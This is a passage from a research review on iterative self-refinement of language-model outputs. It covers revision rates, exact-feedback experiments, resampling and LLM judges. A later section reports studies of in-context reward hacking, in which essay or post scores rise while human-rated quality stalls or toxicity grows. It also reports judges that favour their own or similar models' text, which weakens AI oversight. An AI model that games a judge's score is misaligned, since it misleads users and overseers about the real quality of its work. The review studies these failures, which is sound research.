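The models that Huang and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 problems from 11 fields. The problems ranged from mathematics to law essays and humanities questions. Each came with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. A model could produce up to five versions of each answer.

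Without feedback, pass rates changed little between the first version and the fifth, by −2.5 to +2.6 points, and 20 of the 34 models ended lower than they began. Nine of the eleven proprietary reasoning models improved, but only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. Law was an exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini. This is encouraging for written arguments like the librarian's, but GPT-5 refined poorly in law and well in mathematics, so the advantage may depend on the model.

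Scores rose sharply when the feedback listed the checklist items a model had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%, and eleven models passed 90%, but GPT-5 reached only 79.0%. These scores are generous because the feedback came from the same checklist and judge that decided the final mark.

Lee and colleagues then gave Gemini the full checklist after its first draft, without indicating which items it had missed, and it reached 75.8%. They conclude that models can often make a correction but cannot tell what needs correcting. Huang and colleagues' objection to *Self-Refine* applies here too. The checklist describes the task more fully than the first prompt did, and Gemini might have done nearly as well if the first prompt had included it.

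User comments are a more realistic test than a marking scheme. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the problems in a set of natural conversations without seeing the user's comment, and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% without the comment and 53% with it.

Some recent models do correct themselves. *AhaPro* (2026) compares the answer a model first favours on a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words, with its final answer. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers and changed 6 of 101 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 58%, and would approach 79% if the same rates held over further rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong answers and made no net gain, once the researchers left out a correction between two closely related phrases. Both results concern changed answers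 on one kind of puzzle, so they are weak evidence about a separate editing pass on a long text.

Much of the harm from self-revision still comes from models failing to recognise that an answer is already right. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that checked their own answers kept revising some that were already right, and over several rounds they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

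Training can change both rates. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model attempts a problem, revises its attempt and receives rewards based on whether its answers are right. Only training requires the answer key. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the model could learn to give a better first answer and then repeat it, so the reward has to favour changing a wrong answer to a right one.

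### What two rates leave out

The two-state model assumes that all wrong answers are equally easy to repair. If $d$ is zero and $c$ is not, it predicts that accuracy will approach 100%. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set up almost exactly this case. A language model had up to ten attempts at each problem and retried only those it had got wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and often a worked solution, wrote the feedback without revealing the answer.

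Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15–25% below the level that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a model that used all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the shortfall was 3–8%. AIME has only thirty problems, so its gap amounts to a handful of them, but accuracy levelled off in the same way on all nine tests.

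In most of the remaining failures, the feedback was clear and accurate, but the model did not apply it. These cases made up 63% to 100% of the unsolved problems for two versions of Claude 3.7. Madaan and colleagues had instead traced nearly every failure to poor feedback. When the critic has the answer, the editor apparently becomes the bottleneck. Neither the models' confidence nor their familiarity with the subject explained why they did not apply the feedback. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding those the model had already tried reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

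The most easily repaired answers are fixed first, so $c$ falls from round to round. It may also start lower for stronger models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, and proposes that stronger models make fewer errors but harder ones to repair. If so, a stronger writer has more correct answers that a revision loop could spoil and fewer errors that it could fix.

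The damage rate can change between rounds too. Lee and colleagues tracked how DeepSeek-R1's revisions changed right to wrong and wrong to right, apparently by checklist item, since the shares are far too high for complete answers. In the first revision, 2.6% of the total went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right, which gives $d\approx0.06$ and $c\approx0.03$. In the second, the shares were 19.1% and 8.1%, so $d$ rose to about 0.43 and $c$ to about 0.14. Measuring only the first revision would have led to a serious underestimate of the harm from the second.

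Rates measured in one arrangement may also not apply to another. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution from Mistral for each of 500 arithmetic problems, and Llama's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. In a test on 357 programs that already worked, adding a helper program from another model to the editor's prompt raised the number that the editor broke from 28 to 100.

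The simple recursion also assumes that only the latest answer affects the next round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory* feeds back only that answer, but Self-Refine's editor receives every earlier version and comment. A pipeline that keeps this record could return an earlier version instead of the last. In *BiVerify* (2026), a method for checking and correcting mathematical solutions, 288 wrong answers became right at some point, and 27 of them were wrong again by the end. Returning the correct earlier versions would have prevented those 27 errors, but only if a critic could recognise which versions were correct.

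The model's main limitation for a written report is that it has only two states, so it cannot represent a revision that corrects the Saturday visitor count but deletes the sentence about the missing Sunday bus. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that free-form answers improved in the first round or two and then drifted in meaning, while multiple-choice answers hardly changed. Madaan and colleagues met a similar problem with acronyms, where one quality could improve as another declined. They had the language model score each quality and choose a version by its scores. This method depends on the scores tracking real quality, but they can rise even when the text has not improved.

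## Revision when the feedback is always right

When a revision fails, either the critic gave bad advice or the editor handled good advice badly. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ruled out bad advice by using an ordinary program as the critic. *Feedback Friction*, led by a different Jiang, had come close, but a model wrote its feedback and sometimes got it wrong. A program that counts words and looks for required phrases does not make such mistakes, so any failure comes from the model that revises.

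### The protocol

The model receives a writing task with exact requirements and produces a first draft. The program lists every requirement that the draft breaks. The model then receives all drafts and lists so far and writes a new version. The run ends when a draft meets every requirement, or after eight revisions. The program uses the same rules to produce the feedback and to judge success. Because a run stops at its first success, the damage rate $d$ is zero.

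Jiang and colleagues used three kinds of task:

- Exact-length tasks set a word count, from 10 to 500, and three to five words or phrases that the text must contain. The feedback gives the current count, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrase.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, sometimes at a given position in the text or at the end of a given sentence.
- Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

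A version of the Sunday report might require exactly 500 words, including "Saturday" and "bus". A 500-word draft without "bus" would fail.

All 19 models attempted the same 480 tasks of each kind. The lexical and compositional tasks came from *COLLIE* (2023), a system for constructing writing tasks with checkable constraints. Each of these tasks has a human-written solution, so none is impossible. For a selection of the models, the table shows the percentage of tasks each solved within eight revisions.

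| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
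| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The two best models nearly always succeed, so exact feedback can be enough. Among the other models, size is a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B has a quarter of the parameters of Qwen3 32B but scores 20 points higher on average, mostly because of the exact-length tasks. Prompt format also matters. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.0% of the exact-length tasks with its own chat format and 47.7% with a plain-text one.

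Most drafts that met the length requirements did so only after revision. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.2% of first drafts met them, compared with 32.4% after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. The repair rate $c$ rose from 29% of the remaining failures in the first round to 75% in the fourth. *Feedback Friction* found a decline instead. The rate probably rose here because a partial correction to a word count leaves a smaller error for the next round. Lexical tasks showed the more usual decline, with Llama 3.1 8B repairing 10% of its remaining failures in the first round and 2% in the fourth.

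Allowing more revisions helped little. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 of the failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama.

### The same draft with different editors

A model might succeed more often only because its first drafts are better. To test this, Jiang and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 8B with each of three other models and had both models in each pair revise the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

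| Other model | Its drafts, revised by Llama / by itself | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama / by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6 / 15.8 | 76.2 / 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 / 25.4 | 76.2 / 33.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4 / 8.3 | 76.2 / 12.9 |

Llama won by at least 42 points in every comparison, so the difference lies in how the models revise, though part of it may come from each model keeping its own chat format. The best editor of a draft in a pipeline may therefore be a different model from the one that wrote it.

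### Requested and actual changes

Word counts make it possible to compare the change that the feedback requests with the change that the model makes. Let $W_t$ be the word count after $t$ revisions, $N$ the target, and $\Delta_t$ the change in word count at the next revision. The signed error is

$$e_t = W_t - N, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad e_{t+1} = e_t + \Delta_t$$

Suppose the Sunday report should have 500 words and the first draft has 530. Then $e_0=+30$, and the program requests a cut of 30 words. The editor cuts 42, so $e_1=30-42=-12$. The program now requests 12 more words and the editor adds 5, which gives $e_2=-12+5=-7$. Both edits went in the right direction and reduced the error, but the draft still fails. The program then requests 7 more words. If the editor rewords a sentence without changing its length, $e_3$ is also $-7$, and the program makes the same request again.

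Jiang and colleagues measured these responses directly. They gave ten models the same 72 texts, with requests that ranged from deleting 50 words to adding 50, and plotted each model's median change in word count against the requested change. They call this plot a response curve. A perfect editor's curve would be a straight line, with the actual change always equal to the requested one. They first estimated each model's curve from 24 texts, and it had much the same shape on the 48 others.

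Some curve shapes can keep a run from reaching the target word count. If the editor makes no change when asked for a small one, a small error never goes away. If it always makes twice the requested change, an error of +30 words becomes −30, then +30 again. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words and add too few. Llama 3.1 8B changed the count in the right direction 90% of the time, while Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the count unchanged in half of its edits.

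Post-training produced much of this behaviour, though its effects differed between models. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B went in the right direction only 31% of the time. For Qwen3 8B, tuning reduced the share of edits that made the error larger from 47% to 14%, but raised the share that left the count unchanged from 36% to 50%. The untuned Llama's internal activations seem to have contained the information it needed, since a simple classifier reading them correctly identified whether a draft was too long or too short 90% of the time. The model's edits seldom reflected this information.

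The curves explain only part of what happens in a full run. Gemma 2 9B's curve was fairly close to the ideal line, yet the model solved just 30% of the exact-length tasks. The curve shows only the median, and edits that vary around it miss an exact target. When Jiang and colleagues used the curves to predict edits in real runs, a model's own curve was off by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all models. For six of the nine models in this test, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

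### Runs that return to earlier drafts

In most failed runs, at least one draft was identical, character for character, to an earlier one. This happened in 84.8% of failures on exact-length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks. Usually these runs stopped changing, and the last three drafts were the same in 55%, 49% and 71% of failures respectively. A further 8% to 14% of failures ended in a cycle of two to four drafts.

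As in Self-Refine, the prompt included every earlier version. Here it also listed exactly what was wrong with each one, but the models still repeated earlier versions.

Among exact-length runs still failing after four revisions, the estimated odds of later success were about 95% lower at the highest level of early repetition than with none. This estimate adjusts for the size of the remaining error and several other differences. It doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since a model may repeat itself because it cannot do the task.

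The record of earlier attempts could itself be the cause. Sinha and colleagues had found that models err more when their context contains their own errors. Jiang and colleagues therefore took runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the full dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and its feedback. These are the results for 83 exact-length runs by Llama 3.1 8B and 120 by GLM-4 9B:

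| Effect of deleting the earlier dialogue | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft is new | +42.2 points | +49.2 points |
| Next edit goes in the right direction | +32.5 points | +25.0 points |
| A later draft repeats an earlier one | −33.7 points | −27.5 points |
| Run succeeds in the end | 10.8% → 21.7% | 3.3% → 8.3% |

Deleting the dialogue usually broke the repetition, and the next edits were better. But 65 of the 83 Llama runs and 110 of the 120 GLM runs still failed. Even Llama's improvement in final success is uncertain, because it fell just short of significance under one of the two statistical methods Jiang and colleagues used.

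On lexical and compositional tasks with three other models, deleting the dialogue made a new draft, rather than a repeat, up to 36 points more likely in some combinations of model and task and up to 61 points less likely in others. Part of the reason is that if the first revision repeats the first draft, deleting the dialogue recreates the prompt that led to the repeat. A model that always picks its most likely output will then produce the same draft again, as happened in 199 of 209 such cases. Without these cases, Qwen3 14B's result on one task changed from a 32-point loss to a 13-point gain. Final success hardly changed in nearly all of the combinations.

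A harness can detect an exact repeat by comparing two strings, which takes almost no compute. Clearing the history is then worth trying, but passing the draft to a different model looks more promising, given how well Llama revised other models' drafts. Those were first drafts, though, and a draft that another model is stuck on may be harder to fix.

### Feedback against simply trying again

With a reliable checker, a pipeline also has the option of discarding a failed draft and asking for a new one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared this with revision. They gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four domains, with a program that judged every answer correctly:

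- Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24
- graph colouring, which involves colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match
- Blocksworld, which involves planning how to restack blocks
- Mystery Blocksworld, the same planning problem with the names disguised

In the feedback conditions, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and its prompt contained all its earlier answers. Depending on the condition, the feedback stated only that the answer was wrong, also described the first error, or described every error. In the resampling conditions, GPT-4 received the original prompt each time, and the program kept any correct answer. The figures are percentages solved.

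| Domain | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. The 25-sample column is a reasonable comparison because resampling doesn't lengthen the prompt, so each attempt takes less compute. In three of the domains, it beats every kind of feedback. In one transcript, for example, GPT-4 gave seven wrong answers in a row for the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, each followed by accurate feedback, although 6 × 4 × 1 × 1 would have been correct.

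Blocksworld is a clear exception, though their summary somewhat understates this. Describing the first error raised the result from 60% to 87%, well above resampling. An error in a plan occurs at a specific move, so if the fourth move is impossible because another block is in the way, the model can keep the first three. It can keep much less of an arithmetic expression that fails to make 24.

The checker's verdict also accounted for most of the gain in *GraphInstruct* (2026), where GPT-4o-mini had to produce networks that met given constraints. A pass-or-fail verdict alone improved on unchecked retries by 75% as much as full details did. Detail mattered more in *Feedback Friction*. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME mathematics problems with written feedback, almost 27 points more than when told only that its answer was wrong. But the model that wrote this feedback had seen the solutions,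 so it could hint at the right method as well as describe the error.

Jiang and colleagues did not compare revision with resampling, but their first-draft figures allow a rough estimate for the exact-length tasks. If each of nine fresh drafts succeeded at GPT-5.6 Sol's first-draft rate of 5.2%, at least one would succeed in $1-0.948^9$, or 38%, of tasks. The real figure would be lower, because some tasks are harder than others. Revision reached 99.6%. The same estimate for Llama 3.1 8B is 27%, against 79.4% with revision. For Qwen3 14B it is 19%, against 15.6% with revision, so resampling might have worked as well for that model. Whether exact feedback is worth using therefore depends on the editor as well as the task. The case for resampling is stronger when the feedback comes from the model itself. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), Self-Refine and Reflexion performed worse than repeated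 sampling with equal compute, for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

### Checkable constraints and quality

A high score in these tests is not evidence of good writing. Nearly 95% of the required phrases in the exact-length tasks were single words, so a report on Sunday service could include the required word "bus" and still wrongly claim that buses run all day. Adding a requirement such as accuracy can only reduce the number of drafts that pass, so the success rates are upper limits for a user who needs both the exact length and a good text.

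Jiang and colleagues added automatic checks to the results of two models. When they required a draft to keep all the relevant names and other entities, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell only from 88% to 85%, but Qwen3.7 Plus's fell from 43% to 31%. When they required that an automatic contradiction score for neighbouring sentences not rise, the rates fell to 42% and 19%. These last drops are weak evidence that revision damaged the texts, because random variation would also make the score rise about half the time.

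It is also hard to draw conclusions about writing quality from these low scores. Few readers would mind a 503-word report, and a model that cannot hit 500 words may still be able to strengthen a weak argument. But the tendency to return to earlier answers seems to extend beyond word counts. On multiple-choice questions in *Feedback Friction*, models often stayed with one or two wrong options through several rounds of feedback, even though trying the remaining options would have led them to the right one.

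Real comments on quality are harder to act on than comments about planted faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a large model that received a comment fixed 95.6% of the faults that researchers had deliberately introduced into answers, about 7 points more than in natural conversations. A small model fixed 77.9% of the planted faults, about 25 points more than in natural conversations. No program could check these repairs, so a model judged them. No program can check a revision of the librarian's argument for Sunday opening either. A comment that the argument is weak gives neither the size of the error nor a point at which to stop revising, so the pipeline needs a judge of quality, and that judge can be wrong.

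## Essay writing against an automatic judge

For essays, the judge of quality is often another call to a language model, and its score guides the next revision. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found that when a loop uses the score this way, the score can rise while human readers see no improvement, or even a decline. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system raises the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

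### Five rounds of editing

Pan and colleagues started with 23 human-written personal essays from college applications. In each round, a model acting as judge gave the current essay scores from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, then the same model acting as author rewrote the essay. Each run had five rounds and used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for both roles. The judge and author prompts both contained a rubric that covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

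Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities marked the essays using the same rubric. Three of them marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run. The model also marked each version in a fresh call that left out the earlier versions and comments. These marks did not affect the editing. Pan and colleagues call the model in this role the offline judge, and the model that judges inside the loop the online judge.

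With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The online judge's marks then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. The offline judge's marks stayed close to the human ones. The human and online marks both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human marks levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

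One run shows what the marks rewarded. In the essay, an applicant describes leading a school choral speaking team whose members did not come to practice. These are the online judge's marks:

| Criterion | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Third rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Detail | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Grammar and punctuation | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

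In the first rewrite, GPT-3.5 reworded most sentences but kept the same events, and the mark for detail rose by three points. The judge then asked for deeper reflection. The second rewrite changed the opening paragraph and added two sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration after the joke that had ended the original. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The judge had no criticism of this version, so the author returned it unchanged, but the judge then marked the same text two points lower for detail.

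Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role could see one earlier round of the dialogue or three. With GPT-3.5, the online marks diverged from the human marks when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, but each setting had only 23 essays, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

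The gap was also smaller with GPT-4. Its online judge still scored essays too high in the middle rounds, but the human marks rose in the later ones. This suggests that more capable models are less prone to the problem, although comparing two models cannot show whether size is the reason.

### Why no training is needed

Reward hacking is best known from training, where a model's parameters change to earn more reward. Here the parameters stay fixed, but the loop still searches for text that the judge rewards. The author writes a text, the judge scores it, and the author uses the comments to revise it towards a higher score.

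Suppose the judge's score is $S = Q + B$, where $Q$ is the quality of the text and $B$ is the judge's error. A search for high $S$ finds texts with high $Q$, but also texts with high $B$. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, the share of a gain in score that reflects quality is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

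If quality and the judge's error vary equally between versions, half of the gain in score is real. After a few rounds, the author has already made the easy improvements, and the remaining versions may differ less in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is then only a third of that of the error, a tenth of the gain is real. This explains why quality levels off while the score rises. Quality falls only if some of the changes that raise the score also displease readers, as adding a moral after a joke might.

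In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observed the effect of such a search in translations from Yoruba to English, scored from −25 to 0. A model produced between 1 and 32 translations of each sentence and picked the one it scored highest. The researchers compared the model's scores with an automatic measure based on a reference translation. Llama 2 7B's average overestimate rose from 8.75 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32, and Mixtral's rose from 12.4 to 18.5.

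In the accept-and-retry formula, the false-accept rate $f$ is fixed because each new draft comes from the same source. But editing drafts to win the judge's approval can raise $f$ from round to round.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge rely on the same mistaken shortcuts because they are the same model. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the offline judge was also the same model, yet its marks agreed with the human raters'. The dialogue must have contributed too, perhaps because it showed the online judge that the author had followed its advice. But scores can become inflated without a long dialogue. In Xu and colleagues' ten-round loop, each call included only the latest version or comments, and the overestimate still grew. That loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so it selected directly for the model's errors.

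A judge can measure something accurately and still make the text worse. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose output affects the world and whose later input reflects the result. In one example, a model rewrote Twitter posts to get more engagement. Jane Pan and colleagues report that the posts also became more toxic, in an experiment with simulated people. Engagement is external feedback, which helped with mathematics and code, but it does not measure toxicity.

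### Models that favour their own text

A judge's error may be especially large for text from its own model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose the better of two summaries. For each pair of models, they added together each model's preference for its own summaries over the other's. Two judges that agreed would give a total of 1, whichever model wrote better. The totals were above 1, so at least one model in each pair was biased towards its own summaries.

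GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose along with recognition. When the researchers swapped the labels showing who had written each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own on one of two news collections, but the other showed no clear effect. Panickssery and colleagues do not consider it proven that recognition causes the preference. The choices were also unstable, since reversing the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

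Xu and colleagues found that models overrate their own work more as they revise it. A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations before and after ten rounds of revision. GPT-4's average overestimate rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, with no measurable gain in quality. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes, which GPT-4 first translated as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but kept the mistake. GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

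An overestimate alone does not prove self-preference, because the judge might be lenient towards every text. Xu and colleagues therefore had the models score translations from a different system, and GPT-4 and Gemini scored them too low. The models then paraphrased the same translations in their own style. They scored the paraphrases more generously relative to an automatic quality measure, although that measure had gone down.

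Newer models also show this bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found self-preference in all the models it tested. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o. Models in the Qwen family also tended to favour each other's outputs.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using a different model as the judge removes self-preference in the narrow sense. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Their measure of similarity compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected by chance:

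$$\kappa = \frac{c_\text{observed}-c_\text{expected}}{1-c_\text{expected}}$$

The correction matters because accurate models often agree even when their errors are unrelated. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

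Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

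Kim and colleagues measured agreement on wrong answers in multiple-choice tests, but they also tested a task closer to marking essays. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the pairs by hand. Measured against the human ratings, the errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since any quirk in them counts as an error by both models.

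More recent judges show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on one test of preferences, compared with 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one, which anyone can download. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language-model judges, even at high effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging system.

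These correlations limit what a panel of judges can achieve. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging suppresses errors that differ between judges but not those they share. If $m$ judges each have error variance $\sigma_B^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma_B^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With $\rho=0.42$, five judges would reduce the variance by a little under half, and the reduction could not exceed 58% however many judges were used.

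### Judges and professionals

*Vibe Patenting* (2026) had a model revise patent drafts for nine inventions. The judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the model used the judge's report, and to 6.33 when it had only a general instruction to revise, so about 70% of the gain required no feedback from the judge. The paper warns against assuming that a professional would see an equal improvement in either case. Patent attorneys marked 22 drafts, and their marks for the figures correlated with the judge's at about 0.8, but the judge's were 2.61 points higher on average.

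A judge can therefore rank texts well and still misstate how much they differ. The same happened with code in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026). The judge and a human rater both preferred the revised version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the judge's gap between the versions was 2.8 times as large as the rater's. One rater is too few to show which gap was right.

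### Critics trained by experts

The score should have less error if the critic learns from skilled writers. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, trained critics on paragraphs written by models and edited by professional writers. They treated each edited paragraph as better than its original, and both versions had quality ratings. The critics then picked the better of two texts in five sets of comparisons. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

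| Critic | All five sets | Human against AI text | Same source as the training data | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained critic | 74.3 | 99.8 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| o3 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 70.8 |
| o1 | 51.7 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 7.5 | 37.8 | 53.1 |

GPT-4o chose the AI text over the human one more than 90% of the time, so an editor that followed its scores could make a text sound more like AI writing. The trained critic corrected this preference. But its lead over OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came entirely from two of the five sets, and o3 had the higher average on the other three.

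The test with professional writers is better evidence that the critic is useful. A model drafted 100 texts and produced 20 edited versions of each, and the trained critic chose the best. Nine writers ranked this choice against the first draft and a random edit. The critic's choice had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. Writers agreed with the critic on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point. Chakrabarty and colleagues still consider the results far from expert writing. The test also used the critic only once per text, and its scores might become inflated if a model edited towards them for many rounds.

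*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on possible errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and these rankings provided the reward for training. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

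CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors who spent about fifty minutes on each review. Raters also preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the errors were ChatGPT's own. But CriticGPT reported trivial faults and nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms, so McAleese and colleagues added a setting that controls how many problems a critique lists. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

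McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer confirmed a serious one 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers found problems this serious in 6% of the answers rated flawless. The critic helped people see where to look, but in an automatic loop most of its reports would have had the editor fix an answer without a serious problem.

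### Which remedies have evidence

Nobody has shown that a different judge would have prevented the inflation in the essay experiment, because Pan and colleagues always used the same model as writer and judge. The indirect evidence for using a different judge is good. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, checking worked best when the two models came from different families. The low correlation between leading and open-weight judges also suggests that some pairings share few errors, though the open-weight judges were less accurate on the same test. Switching to another company's model may not help by itself, so builders should measure how similar the models' mistakes are.

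The GPT-3.5 essays provide direct but narrow evidence for using separate contexts. The offline judge's agreement with people suggests that a fresh call, which scores the drafts without guiding the editor, could serve as a safeguard for little extra compute. If the scores from the judge in the loop rise but those from the fresh call do not, the improvement is doubtful. This check works less well if the pipeline uses the fresh scores to choose drafts, because it then also selects for that judge's errors.

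How well early stopping works depends on what decides when to stop. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that without a judging step, a model's ninth version of an answer beat its sixth only 40% of the time. It added a judge that ends the loop when a revision is no better. But Xu and colleagues' loop also accepted only revisions that the model scored higher, and the overestimate still grew. A fixed limit of one or two rounds avoids this problem. It also fits the essay results, where most of the improvement that people noticed came in the first round, although a newer model might benefit from more rounds.

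People have helped more by checking a judge than by writing the comments for revision. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which an automatic judge did not outperform highly trained annotators, but the two combined did best. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), revisions based on expert critiques more often needed no further work, but the difference was not statistically significant. For a quick spot check, the librarian could read the first and last drafts of a few reports without knowing which was which, and see whether the judge scored the preferred draft higher.

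## Proof writing with a trained checker

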